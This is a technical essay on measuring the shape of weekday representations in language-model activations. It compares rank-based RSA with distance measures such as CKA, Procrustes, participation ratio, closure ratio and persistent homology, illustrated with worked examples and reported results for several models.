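These were small networks trained for the purpose, but the arithmetic applies to any set of distances. It explains why a smaller natural ring had no effect on either score in the earlier example of two perpendicular rings. With the every-other-day order, the natural ring could have up to 44% as much variance as the imposed one, or about 31% of the total, without changing the rank of any pair. A near-zero natural score therefore can't show that the natural order has disappeared from Gemma-31B's activations. To find out, a researcher would have to look for it in the directions with less variance.

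### When the same function has different distances

Two networks can also perform the same task with different distances between their activations. Braun (2025) found several families of solutions for two-layer linear networks that have the same minimal training error but different internal representations.

*Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) gives an example in which the inputs are directions around a circle and four artificial neurons have preferred directions 90 degrees apart. Each neuron's response is the cosine of the angle between the input and its preferred direction, or zero if that cosine is negative. Rotating all four preferred directions by any shared angle $\varphi$ gives another code from which a linear readout can recover the input perfectly, provided the readout's weights rotate too.

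But the distances between the activations change. Take four inputs at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. The similarity between neighbours, measured by the dot product, is $\sin\varphi\cos\varphi$ for rotations from 0 to 90 degrees. It therefore ranges from 0 to 0.5, while the similarity between opposites is always 0. The corresponding Euclidean distances are:

| Rotation $\varphi$ | Similarity of neighbours | Distance between neighbours | Distance between opposites |
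|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 15° | 0.25 | 1.22 | 1.41 |
| 45° | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.41 |

At 45 degrees, the four activations form a flat square. At 0 degrees, all four are equally far apart, so their distances can't be ranked and the RSA score is undefined. At every angle between 0 and 90 degrees, neighbours are closer than opposites, so the score against a ring of four is exactly 1. Near 0 or 90 degrees, the activations form a ring in which all four are almost equally far apart.

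This is an argument for using ranks. The distances differ between these codes, although the codes support the same tasks equally well, while the ranks capture the circular order they share. But a researcher asking whether the ring is flat needs to know the difference between a square and a near-equidistant ring, which the ranks leave out. Ranks may also change when the inputs have more dimensions. In a network trained on three-dimensional inputs, the similarities between inputs at right angles fell into three groups, each with its own value. The three values changed in a correlated way during training, but a suitable rotation can raise any one of them above the other two, so the order of the pairs can change.

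If each neuron still responds to half the circle, the effect shrinks as neurons are added. The range falls from 0.5 with four neurons to about 0.10 with eight and 0.025 with sixteen. However, training can leave a larger network with few effective neurons. In some of Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth's experiments, networks with 15 neurons ended up with only four distinct preferred directions or only four active neurons. They also trained 1,000 networks to reproduce an image of a handwritten character at different rotations. The similarities between activations varied with the position of the neurons' preferred directions, but the reconstruction error did not.

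Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth conclude that two similarity matrices can differ without a difference in function, as long as the task treats every rotation alike. Questions about the redefined week come close to meeting this condition, since moving k places works the same way from any day. Ordinary text doesn't meet it, because people write different things about Saturday and Tuesday. No one has shown how large the effect is for weekdays in a language model.

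### Choosing a layer and a token

When David and Fomin scored every layer of the two large models, the natural score fell to zero over the same layers where the imposed score rose. Someone who scored only a middle layer would therefore have found that the imposed order had displaced the natural order less fully.

They chose a depth three quarters of the way through because the imposed score had levelled off there, and used the same depth for every model. Jeong instead chose the layer where the emotions were most distinct from one another, which was between 25% and 58% of the way through. Either rule is safer than choosing the layer with the highest RSA score, because the best of 60 scores tends to be high partly by chance. A permutation test of that score would have to choose the best layer again for every shuffle.

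Gemma-31B's weekdays followed different orders at the weekday token and at the end of the sentence, so the choice of token also affects comparisons within a study. When David and Fomin compared the usual week with a declared cycle, line and tree, they took activations for the usual week at the weekday token and for the declared shapes at the last token of the prompt. Differences between the usual week and the declared shapes could come from the choice of token as well as from the declaration.

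### What averaging over questions removes

The question can affect an activation far more than the item does. David and Fomin tested Gemma-31B's family tree of nouns with 36 types of question, and found that the type of question accounted for 97% of the variance in the nouns' positions. Each type moved the whole tree to a different place. An uneven mix of questions across items could therefore outweigh the differences between the items themselves. If Monday appeared in more one-step questions than Tuesday, for example, their centroids could differ because of the questions rather than the days.

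A balanced design makes these shifts cancel, but the average can still look tidier than the arrangement for any one question. After David and Fomin removed the shifts, the arrangements for the separate question types correlated at 0.70 with the average arrangement. Individual nouns still varied in position by three quarters of the typical distance between a parent and its child. Scoring each question type separately as well is therefore useful. For the weekdays, David and Fomin scored each number of steps separately, and Gemma-31B's imposed score ranged from 0.71 to 0.88.

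### The item or the coming answer?

The activation at the last token might represent the coming answer rather than the day in the question. RSA can't distinguish the two when every question asks for the same number of steps. For example, if every question asks for the next day, starting days two steps apart have answers two steps apart, so a ring of answers gets the same score as a ring of starting days.

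Averaging over one to six steps doesn't solve this. Suppose the activation represented only the answer, with the vector $w_d$ for answer $d$, and the model always answered correctly. Each starting day $e$ would have the other six days as its answers, so its centroid would be

$$c_e=\frac{1}{6}\sum_{d\neq e}w_d=\frac{1}{6}\Big(\sum_d w_d-w_e\Big)$$

The difference between two centroids would then be $c_e-c_{e'}=-(w_e-w_{e'})/6$. The starting days would have the same arrangement as the answers, but inverted and one sixth the size. Neither change affects ranks or centred cosines, so the score would be the same. Averaging shrinks the answers' contribution, but it can still dominate if the starting days contribute nothing larger.

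Correct answers alone could produce a high imposed score only if the answer vectors followed the declared order. In that case, the prompt would still have reshaped the model's representation of the week, but the representation at the last token would be that of the answers.

The earlier results for bare mentions and short stories are some evidence that the activation also represents the starting day, because those prompts did not call for a weekday as an answer. Qwen-27B's matrices for one step and for one to six steps also had a correlation of 0.93, though neither fitted an even ring well. If the activations represented only correct answers, any unevenness in the ring would move by one place between the two matrices. For an open line, that shift would reduce the correlation to 0.42, so the high correlation suggests that the unevenness comes from the starting days. This evidence is weak because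 both matrices include one-step questions and the model often answered the longer ones incorrectly. The argument is less convincing for Gemma-31B, whose correlation was 0.74.

Adding questions about seven steps would make a better test. Seven steps after any day is the same day, so each starting day would have each of the seven days as an answer exactly once. If the activation represented only correct answers, all seven centroids would be identical. Any remaining arrangement would have to come from the starting days or the model's mistakes. The researcher could check for the effect of mistakes by giving equal weight to each answer the model actually gave.

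## Would comparing the distances themselves reveal the shape?

Comparing the distances can reveal the shape, but a single correlation between distances usually doesn't. The right-angle path and the near-equidistant ring, which both get perfect rank scores, also score at least 0.93 on the two most common distance-based measures. Plotting the distances, or trying to lay one shape over the other, distinguishes the path from the straight line and the near-equidistant ring from the flat ring much more clearly.

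### Pearson correlation and matrix cosine

The simplest alternative to Spearman's correlation is Pearson's correlation between the measured distances $d_p$ and the template's distances $t_p$:

$$r=\frac{\sum_p (d_p-\bar d)(t_p-\bar t)}{\sqrt{\sum_p (d_p-\bar d)^2\;\sum_p (t_p-\bar t)^2}}$$

It stays the same if we add a constant to every distance or multiply every distance by a positive number. The matrix cosine omits the averages:

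$$\cos(d,t)=\frac{\sum_p d_p t_p}{\sqrt{\sum_p d_p^2\;\sum_p t_p^2}}$$

Multiplying every distance in one matrix by the same positive constant doesn't change the cosine between two distance matrices, but adding a constant can change it. A cosine of exactly 1 therefore means that the distances are proportional and the two arrangements have the same metric shape.

On the right-angle path, days $k$ steps apart lie at distance $\sqrt k$, while the straight-line template puts them at distance $k$. Over the 21 pairs of weekdays, the products $k\sqrt k$ sum to 101.98, the values of $k^2$ to 196, and the squares of $\sqrt k$ to 56. The matrix cosine is therefore $101.98/\sqrt{196\times 56}\approx 0.97$. Subtracting the mean from each set of distances first gives the Pearson correlation, $r=14.20/\sqrt{46.67\times 4.39}\approx 0.99$. The path turns 90 degrees at every day between its ends, yet both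 values are close to 1 and could be mistaken for strong evidence of a straight line.

Pearson's correlation does even worse on rings. In the near-equidistant ring, points $k$ steps apart are $0.99+0.01k$ apart in distance, which gives 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02 for one, two and three steps, so the correlation between distances and step counts is exactly 1. The flat ring, with distances of 1.00, 1.80 and 2.25, gets 0.99. The matrix cosine correctly scores the flat ring higher, at 0.99 against 0.93, but 0.93 is a poor score, because seven exactly equidistant points, which have no order, also get 0.93.

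Pearson's correlation ignores a constant added to every distance, which is useful when noise has inflated the distances. *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity* (Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues, 2020) shows that noise affecting all items equally adds the same amount to every squared distance. But the correlation also ignores real differences of this kind. In one of the paper's simulations, two hypotheses grouped the items identically and differed only in the ratio of between-group to within-group distances, and Pearson's correlation distinguished them no better than chance.

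They recommend removing the noise from the distances instead. For language models, a researcher could split the prompts into two halves, A and B, and compute the difference between the Monday and Tuesday centroids in each half, $\delta_A$ and $\delta_B$. The estimated squared distance is the dot product $\delta_A\cdot\delta_B$. If the effects of wording in the two halves are independent, they cancel on average, but the estimate is more variable. Squaring a single difference instead multiplies each error by itself, which always adds to the distance. The correction matters because adding a constant to every squared distance makes a flat ring look more like a near-equidistant one.

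### Whitening and centred kernel alignment

Distances that share an item also share its errors. Diedrichsen and colleagues calculate that the errors of two such distances correlate at 0.25 when noise is equal and independent and the items have no true differences. They report that ignoring this correlation led to 3–12% fewer correct choices between hypotheses in earlier simulations.

Their remedy, called whitening, gives less weight to the combinations of distances that noise disturbs most. If $V$ is the matrix that describes how the errors vary together, and $d$ and $t$ are now lists of squared distances, the whitened cosine is

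$$\frac{d^{\top}V^{-1}t}{\sqrt{(d^{\top}V^{-1}d)\,(t^{\top}V^{-1}t)}}$$

Noise affects the overall level of the distances most. With seven items, its variance in that direction is seven times its variance in the least affected directions. Whitening therefore gives less weight to the large average distance that the flat and near-equidistant rings share, and the cosine between their squared distances falls from 0.89 to 0.61. For the straight line and the right-angle path, the cosine falls only from 0.95 to 0.94.

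Machine-learning researchers often compare networks by centred kernel alignment (CKA), which starts from similarities rather than distances. It subtracts the average activation from each item and takes the dot product of every pair of items, including each item with itself. This gives a table $G$ for each arrangement, and linear CKA is the cosine between the tables:

$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{ij}G^A_{ij}G^B_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij}(G^A_{ij})^2\;\sum_{ij}(G^B_{ij})^2}}$$

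Diedrichsen and colleagues prove that CKA equals the whitened cosine between ordinary squared distances, provided the noise is equal and independent. CKA is unaffected by position, rotation, reflection and overall scale, so a CKA of exactly 1 guarantees that two sets of activations have the same metric shape.

A CKA of 0.94 guarantees much less, because CKA gives extra weight to the directions with the most variance. The first principal component of the right-angle path contains 63% of its variance, but CKA uses squared variances, which raises that component's share to 91%. The bends are mostly in the other five components, so they have little effect on CKA.

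Diedrichsen and colleagues warn that whitened cosines are often close to 1 for most hypotheses. They suggest comparing each score with the score of a baseline in which all items are equally distinct.

### Laying one shape over the other

Procrustes analysis moves, rotates, reflects and rescales one set of points to fit the other as closely as possible, then measures what remains. Let $X$ and $Y$ contain the coordinates of the items, one row per item, after subtracting the average and scaling each table so that its squared entries add up to 1. (If one has fewer dimensions, we add columns of zeros.) The residual is

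$$\min_{s,\,Q}\lVert Y-sXQ\rVert^2 = 1-\Big(\sum_i\sigma_i\Big)^2$$

where $Q$ is a rotation or reflection, $s$ is a scale factor, and the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of $X^{\top}Y$, which measure how much the two shapes have in common along matched directions. The Procrustes distance is usually the square root of this residual. It ignores the same changes as CKA, but doesn't favour the largest directions as strongly.

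The template's distances must be ones that real points can have. Step counts along a line meet this condition, but those around a ring of seven don't. Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday would have distances of 1, 1 and 2, so they would have to lie on a straight line, as would every later set of three consecutive days. All seven days would then lie on one line, with Sunday 6 steps from Monday instead of 1. The ring comparisons below therefore use straight-line distances between points on a flat ring. The "no order" template is seven equidistant points.

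| Measure | Right-angle path against line | No order against line | Near-equidistant ring against flat ring | No order against flat ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson | 0.99 | undefined | 0.99 | undefined |
| Matrix cosine | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| CKA | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Procrustes residual | 38% | 83% | 65% | 67% |

After the best rotation and scaling, a straight line leaves 38% of the variance in the right-angle path unexplained. A flat ring leaves 65% of the variance in the near-equidistant ring unexplained, almost as much as it leaves for points with no order. Residuals this large show that the shapes differ.

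In real data, fitting the centroids from one half of the prompts to those from the other half would show how much of the residual comes from noise. If the two sets of centroids fit each other much better than either fits a flat ring, the ring is the wrong shape.

### Plotting the distances

A scatter plot of measured against predicted distances shows how the shape differs from the template, which a large residual alone doesn't. The plot is called a Shepard diagram, a name from non-metric scaling, where it compares the dissimilarities in the data with the distances on the map.

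If the seven days lie on a straight line, the plotted points fall on a line through the origin. For the right-angle path, the plot bends, because the measured distance rises only from 1 to 2.45 while the prediction rises from 1 to 6. The near-equidistant ring gives a nearly horizontal row of points that would meet the vertical axis at 0.99 if extended. The vertical axis has to start at zero, because an axis running only from 1.00 to 1.02 would make this row look like a diagonal. The vertical spread at each step count also shows whether some pairs of days are farther apart than others with the same step count.

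David and Fomin released their cached data and code, so making this kind of plot for the redefined week should take little work.

A researcher can quantify what the plot shows by fitting several distance functions and comparing their errors. For the open shapes, the candidates are $sk$ for a straight line, $s\sqrt k$ for a right-angle path, and $s\sin(15^\circ k)$ for a semicircle, each with a free scale $s$. Kruskal's stress formula can measure the error, with the fitted function in place of his rank-based values. On a perfect right-angle path, the stress is 0.23 for the straight-line function and zero for the square-root function. On a perfect semicircle, it is 0.13 for the straight-line function. The comparison works only if the noise in the distances is smaller than these gaps. The functions also should not include a free constant, because $a+sk$ fits the near-equidistant ring perfectly.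 Pearson's correlation has the same problem.

### Rival distance functions in language models

Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, fitted competing distance functions to language models' representations of dates, times and durations. Their prompts described three people's actions, such as Anna taking a bus on the 16th of January, and ended with a cue such as "The first person that took a bus was". For each distance function, they looked for a three-dimensional linear projection of the activations in which the distances matched those given by the function, then computed the stress on held-out prompts.

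The seven functions include pairs that a rank correlation can't distinguish, such as a line and a semicircle, or step counts round a ring and straight-line distances across a circle. For dates, the circle fitted best in most models, but step counts round the ring fitted best in the base version of Llama-3.2-3B. Durations from one day to four years fitted a logarithmic line. When the question was about who acted in a given season, the dates instead formed clusters at the last token of the prompt. The fit was far worse with randomly assigned labels, so the method does not simply find whatever shape is tested for.

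However, different shapes often had similar scores, and many tasks had high scores for more than one topology type. Tiblias and colleagues found a statistically clear best-scoring shape for each task only after resampling the data 500 times and testing the resulting ranks. More resamples can make even a tiny difference significant, so the test does not show that the best-scoring shape fits much better than the others. They suggest that a model may hold several valid geometries at once.

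The projection also makes their claim weaker than one about the metric shape of the activations. A near-equidistant ring becomes a perfect circle when projected onto the right plane, so the circular hypothesis would fit it perfectly. The method tests whether the shape exists in some subspace of the activations, regardless of what the other dimensions contain. With only seven weekday centroids, it would test nothing unless some days were held out, because seven points that span six dimensions can be projected onto any seven positions. Dates avoid this problem because a year has many more dates than a week has days.

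### Cosine similarity and distance along a manifold

Another approach is to match only the short distances. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) argue in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* that cosine similarity has a definite meaning for items that are close together, and that this is enough to recover distances along a curve. They use the term "representation manifold" for the curve or surface that the activations trace as a concept changes, for example from the year 1900 to 1999.

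They assume that each value $z$ of the concept has its own direction $\phi(z)$, a vector of length 1 that changes continuously with $z$, and that for nearby values

$$\phi(z)\cdot\phi(z')=g\big(d(z,z')^2\big)$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the values, such as the number of years, and $g$ is an unknown smooth function that decreases at zero. Since a vector of length 1 has cosine 1 with itself, $g(0)=1$. The squared straight-line distance between the two vectors is $2-2g(d^2)$, which for small $d$ is approximately $-2g'(0)\,d^2$. A small step of size $d$ in the concept therefore has length $\sqrt{-2g'(0)}\,d$ in the activations. Adding up many small steps gives the theorem:

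$$\text{length along the manifold}=\sqrt{-2g'(0)}\times\text{length in the concept}$$

The theorem doesn't determine how the curve bends, and its assumption about $g$ excludes some curves. On a right-angle path, the squared distance grows in proportion to the number of steps rather than to its square. If that pattern continued at ever smaller scales, dividing a step into $n$ parts would give $n$ pieces of length $1/\sqrt n$, and their total length, $\sqrt n$, would grow without limit. We can't tell from seven weekdays whether this happens, because no two of them are closer than one step.

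Modell and colleagues tested the idea on three examples. They used OpenAI text embeddings, which are vectors that each summarise a whole text, for colours and dates of the year, and GPT-2 small's activations for the years of the twentieth century. They estimated the distance between two points along the manifold by linking each point to its nearest neighbours and adding up the lengths of the links on the shortest route.

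The years show that points can be in the right order without having the expected spacing. Their positions along the curve had a Spearman correlation of over 0.99 with the calendar, but the distances along the curve were not proportional to the number of years, because recent years were farther apart. Modell and colleagues then replaced each year with the logarithm of 2019 minus the year (OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019). The correlation for position did not change, but the distances now had a Pearson correlation of 0.99 with the hypothesized distances. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is nearly six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901.

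That result is suggestive, but they chose the logarithmic scale after the first one had failed, and Pearson's correlation is a lenient test. If the logarithmic scale were exactly right, ordinary calendar distances would still correlate at about 0.93 with distances along the curve. The 0.97 they report for dates is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, although they describe the plot as clearly linear. They call the evidence for colours weak. For the text embeddings, the pattern appeared only after projecting onto a few principal components, and the omitted components often had clear structure too. They warn that a single false link between distant points can ruin the estimated distances, so researchers often have to remove links by hand.

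They did not test weekdays or months, but they redrew earlier plots of both from Mistral 7B in three dimensions. The circles seen in the two-dimensional plots also rise and fall along the third component.

### What later work found

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared distances in Llama-3.1-8B's activations with distances between its answers. They asked questions such as what day is four days after Monday, averaged the activations for each correct answer, and drew a smooth curve through the averages. They drew a second curve through the model's output probabilities, with distances based on the square roots of the probabilities. Pearson correlations with distances along the output curve were:

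| Task | Distance along the activation curve | Straight-line distance between activations |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that the two curves have approximately the same geometry. This holds for lengths along the curves, but those lengths don't depend on how the curves bend. Any two open curves with evenly spaced points would therefore have a correlation of 1 in this test.

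The straight-line column gives more information about the bends. A flat ring of evenly spaced weekdays would score 0.99 there, so Llama's 0.89 suggests that the gaps are uneven or the ring isn't flat. A right-angle path with evenly spaced points would score at least 0.97, however many points it had. The 0.36 for ages probably means that the activations stop getting farther apart after a few years of age, or that the curve loops back towards itself.

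For weekdays, it is also unclear whether the curve between the days means anything. *Spokes, not a Ring* drew a curve by the same method and moved Llama's activation along it at a constant speed. At layer 2, the model's output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly in between, so equal lengths along that curve don't correspond to equal changes in output. The change was smoother at layer 28, where Wurgaft and colleagues worked. The objection is weaker for years or dates, where the items lie close together along the curve.

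Cowley and colleagues cite the work of Modell and colleagues as their reason for using ranks, but that work doesn't show that cosine distances stay in the right order when concepts are far apart. Modell and colleagues found that the cosines for dates were inconsistent with the calendar at large distances. The high rank correlation they report is for the positions of years along a curve, not for the cosines between distant pairs.

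### When ranks are still the better choice

A better reason for using ranks is that distance-based scores can depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. Raw cosine distances, as noted earlier, are nearly proportional to squared straight-line distances when anisotropy is strong. On the right-angle path, the squared distances are exactly 1, 2, 3 and so on, so they match the step-count template perfectly:

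| Shape | Pearson, plain distances | Pearson, squared distances |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Right-angle path | 0.99 | 1.00 |

A researcher who correlated raw cosine distances with step counts would conclude that the right-angle path was closer to a straight line. The Spearman score is 1 in all four cases, so it neither identifies the shape nor favours the wrong one.

Squaring the template too would fix this example, but only because the hypothesis here is exact. Most hypotheses about meaning, like the step counts for weekdays, are guesses about the order of the distances, not their sizes. Diedrichsen and colleagues recommend rank correlations in that case, and the other measures when a hypothesis predicts differences or ratios.

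Distances can support claims about the activations themselves even though their scale is unknown. The straight-line distances between seven centroids determine whether the centroids lie on a flat circle, even if we don't know what difference in meaning a distance of 2 represents. But we can't determine from the activations alone whether the model treats Wednesday as twice as far from Monday as Tuesday is, because they don't give us a scale for differences in meaning.

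## Which other measurements can check a claim about shape?

Researchers can check a claim about a ring by measuring the gap between its last and first items, the number of dimensions the centroids occupy, and the size of the hole they surround. David and Fomin report all three for declared orders, along with two-dimensional plots and the models' answers. For Gemma-31B, the results favour a closed ring, but not a flat one. All of these except the answers use the same kind of centroids as the RSA score, so they can't reveal a fault in the centroids.

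### Principal-component plots and crossings

The usual evidence that weekdays lie on a circle in a model's activations is a plot of the first two principal components. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2024) shows such plots for weekdays in Mistral 7B and months in Llama 3 8B, using prompts such as "Two days from Monday is".

The ring is not always in the first two components, though. *Spokes, not a Ring* combined seven weekdays with 22 clock times in sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}." The first component mostly encoded the time, and the weekday ring was in the second and third, so a plot of the first two would have shown the ring roughly edge-on.

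David and Fomin assess a plot by joining the items in the declared order and counting how often the path crosses itself. They call this ring planarity, although it doesn't measure flatness. If seven points lie around a circle, joining them in order gives no crossings, joining every other point gives seven, and a random order averages 4.7. Across the eight models, those with higher imposed RSA scores tended to have fewer crossings (Spearman correlation 0.93).

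Several shapes can produce a plot without crossings. The near-equidistant ring described earlier plots as a perfect circle. An open arrangement can also avoid crossings, because items in a simple order often plot as an arch, known as a horseshoe.

Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, explain where the arch comes from. They mapped 401 members of the 2005 US House of Representatives by how often each pair voted differently, and the members formed two horseshoes, roughly one for each party. Their model places legislators at even intervals along a line from 0 to 1. It replaces each distance $d$ with $1-e^{-d}$, which compresses the large distances because only the small ones are reliable. The two main coordinates of a legislator at position $x$ are then approximately proportional to

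$$\sin\big(3.67(x-\tfrac12)\big)\quad\text{and}\quad\cos\big(6.39(x-\tfrac12)\big)$$

The sine is negative at one end of the line and positive at the other. The cosine is lowest at both ends and highest in the middle. Plotting one against the other gives an arch, although the legislators differ only in their position along the line.

The right-angle path is closely related to this model. The derivation uses $1-e^{-d}$ in place of a squared distance, and for nearby points this is almost equal to $d$. Squared distances between nearby points therefore grow almost in proportion to the number of steps, as they do on the right-angle path. Diaconis and colleagues add that much of their analysis still holds with $d$ in place of $1-e^{-d}$, which gives exactly the right-angle path.

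With seven clean points, the arch is easy to distinguish from a ring. On the plot of a right-angle path, the two ends are 4.1 times as far apart as neighbouring days are on average. With noisy points the difference is less obvious, particularly if the researcher joins the last day to the first, which turns the arch into a closed loop without crossings.

To show that their plots are faithful, David and Fomin compared RSA scores computed from two dimensions, three dimensions and the full activations. For one scramble of the weekdays, Gemma-31B scored 0.81, 0.85 and 0.82. This shows that the distances have a similar order in the plot and in the full space, but not that the omitted dimensions contain little variance, since a near-equidistant ring would get the same score in two dimensions as in six. In Qwen-27B, the score fell from 0.78 in two dimensions to 0.65 in the full space, so its plot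 makes the ring look tidier than it is.

### The gap between the last item and the first

The closure ratio measures the opening directly by comparing the last-to-first distance with the typical distance between neighbours. David and Fomin describe it as an adaptation of a horseshoe diagnostic from Diaconis and colleagues, who analyse the coordinates behind the plot rather than a ratio of distances.

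David and Fomin don't state which distance they used for the ratio. Since they computed their dissimilarity matrices from cosine distances after mean-centring, they may have used those here too. The choice changes what an open arrangement should score. Taking "typical" to mean the average over neighbours, the ideal values for seven days are:

| Arrangement | Straight-line distance | Cosine distance after centring |
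|---|---|---|
| Even ring | 1 | 1 |
| Horseshoe with one empty place | 1.85 | 2.6 |
| Right-angle path | 2.45 | 3.0 |
| Semicircle | 3.86 | 6.4 |
| Straight line | 6 | 6 |

(The cosine value for the straight line again assumes that the middle day lies slightly to one side.)

When the prompts stated the return to the first day, Gemma-31B's ratio was 1.09, which fits a closed ring under either distance. A plain list gave 2.09. If the ratio uses straight-line distances, that value falls between those for a horseshoe and a right-angle path. If it uses centred cosines, 2.09 is below the horseshoe's value, so the plain list may already have produced a ring with a modest gap. A straight line is unlikely in either case.

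A closure ratio near 1 is very weak evidence of a ring unless the RSA score is also good. Seven equidistant points have a ratio of exactly 1, and any arrangement unrelated to the declared order also averages 1, because the last and first days are then no different from any other pair. Gemma-31B is unlikely to have either arrangement, because its imposed score was 0.87 in the main experiment, where the prompt also stated that the order wraps around.

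The ratio also depends heavily on one distance out of 21, and the weekday values are averages over only three scrambles. But it can show what brought the ends together, which the RSA score can't. In one condition, David and Fomin stated the wrap by position number, so the prompt never put the names of the last and first days together. Gemma-31B's ratio was 1.47, about 60% of the way from the open value to the closed one. Qwen-27B's was 1.85, close to its 1.96 for the plain list. Gemma-31B therefore seems to respond to the relation itself, while Qwen-27B may need the two names to appear side by side.

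### How many dimensions the ring occupies

The participation ratio counts the dimensions that carry variance. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the centroids along principal component $i$, the ratio is

$$\text{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

It equals 1 if all the variance lies along one component and $k$ if it is divided equally among $k$ components. For seven days, the ideal values are:

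| Arrangement | Participation ratio |
|---|---|
| Straight line | 1 |
| Semicircle | 1.5 |
| Flat ring | 2 |
| Right-angle path | 2.3 |
| Near-equidistant ring | 6.0 |

David and Fomin measured it for weekdays with no declared order and with three declared shapes, averaging over ten scrambles:

| Declared shape | Gemma-31B | Qwen-27B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Cycle | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| Line | 1.5 | 2.7 |
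| Tree | 1.8 | 2.1 |

They take a ratio of about 1 to indicate a line and a ratio of 2 or more to indicate a ring. This rule misclassifies the right-angle path, which is open but has a ratio of 2.3. With more items, the path's ratio rises but never exceeds 2.5. Noise can also make a straight line look like a ring. If 69% of the variance lies along a straight line and the other 31% is spread evenly over the remaining five dimensions, the ratio is 2, the same as for a perfect flat ring. Qwen-27B's ratio of 2.7 for the declared line could therefore come from a line that bends, a noisy straight line, or a ring that opened only partly.

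The ratio doesn't identify the topology type in general. Qwen-27B's declared tree has a ratio of 2.1, which is closer to a flat ring's ratio than that of its declared cycle. A low ratio can also come from two tight clusters or from one day far from the other six. Gemma-31B's ratio of 1.5 for the declared line matches that of a semicircle, but the ratio doesn't depend on which day is which, so it can't show that the days lie along the curve in order.

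It is more useful as a test of flatness, which the RSA score can't provide. Gemma-31B's declared cycle occupies about four dimensions, where a flat ring needs two. Suppose a share $s$ of the variance lies equally along the two dimensions of a circle, and the rest is spread evenly over the other four. Then

$$\text{PR}=\frac{1}{\dfrac{s^2}{2}+\dfrac{(1-s)^2}{4}}$$

and a ratio of 4 gives $s=2/3$. If all the days are equally far from the centre, as on an even ring, days one, two and three steps apart then have distances in the proportion 1 to 1.24 to 1.41, compared with 1 to 1.80 to 2.25 on a flat ring.

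The raw cosines discussed earlier support roughly this shape. Natural neighbours were 1.5 times as far apart as imposed ones, which is about half the ratio expected on a flat ring but matches a ring with two thirds of its variance in the plane. The two measurements came from different prompts, so their close agreement may be partly luck, but both suggest a ring with substantial variance outside its plane.

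Some of that variance could be noise. David and Fomin averaged each day's activations over 12 prompts in this experiment, and differences in how each prompt affects each day's activations would add variance in every direction. The amount of extra variance also seems to vary between experiments. For one scramble in their main experiment, the first three components contained 88% of Gemma-31B's variance, so the participation ratio is at most 3.8. Splitting the prompts into halves, as suggested earlier, would show how much of the extra variance is repeatable.

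### Loops and their lifetimes

Persistent homology tests for a hole in the middle of the points. The usual version gradually raises a distance threshold, joining every pair of points closer than the threshold with an edge and filling in a triangle wherever three points are all joined to each other. A loop is "born" when edges close around an empty space and "dies" when triangles fill that space. Researchers usually treat short-lived loops as noise and long-lived ones as real structure (Tang, García-Redondo and colleagues, 2026, *Topological Signatures of Grokking*).

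On a flat ring of seven days with neighbours 1 apart, the loop appears at a threshold of 1. At 1.80, edges also join days two steps apart, but the triangles they create lie along the rim and leave the middle open. At 2.25, edges join every pair of days and the hole is filled, so the loop's lifetime is 1.25. On the near-equidistant ring, the loop appears at 1.00 and is filled at 1.02, a lifetime of 0.02. A straight line, a semicircle and a right-angle path have no loop at any threshold. The horseshoe with one empty place has a loop with a lifetime of 0.57, less than half that of the flat ring.

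The lifetime therefore separates two rings that have the same RSA score. Only the sizes of the distances reveal this difference. The order of the distances alone determines which loops appear and which edges create and fill them, so finding a loop without measuring its lifetime would not distinguish the rings. Lifetimes are also fairly robust. *The Shape of Word Embeddings* (2024) notes that persistent homology is stable, meaning that a small shift in the points changes the births and deaths only slightly.

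The method ignores which item is which, so it would find the same loop whether the weekdays followed the natural order or the declared one. David and Fomin avoided this problem by testing everyday nouns, which have no natural order. They divided the lifetime of the longest loop by the corresponding lifetime for random points, matched in number and dimension:

| Model | Declared cycle | Declared tree |
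|---|---|---|
| Gemma-31B | 11.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemma-E2B | 8.4 | not given |
| Qwen-27B | not given | 4.7 |

Relative to the random baseline, the cycle's loop in Gemma-31B lasted nearly six times as long as the tree's, which is good evidence that the two declarations produced different arrangements. Qwen-27B's tree is harder to interpret. It would have no loop if distances in the activations matched path lengths along the tree, but its loop lasted more than half as long, relative to the baseline, as the cycle's in Gemma-E2B. We can't tell how well the test separates the two shapes in Qwen-27B without a figure for that model's own cycle.

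These multiples also don't show how long the loops lasted relative to the distance between neighbours. Random points in many dimensions are almost equally far apart, so their loops have very short lifetimes. For points drawn from a normal distribution in $D$ dimensions, the distances typically vary by about $1/\sqrt{2D}$ of their average, which is 21% in 11 dimensions but 1% in 5,000. If David and Fomin drew random points with as many dimensions as the activations, a loop that lasted 11.5 times as long as the baseline could still have a much shorter lifetime than the loop of a flat ring. They could resolve this by reporting the lifetime divided by the neighbour distance.

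They describe the test as confirmatory because seven to twelve points produce very few loops. Other studies use many more points. *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026), for example, used 250 activations at a time and repeated the calculation on 64 random subsets of 160. Seven centroids are too few for that kind of resampling.

### Were these the first loops found this way?

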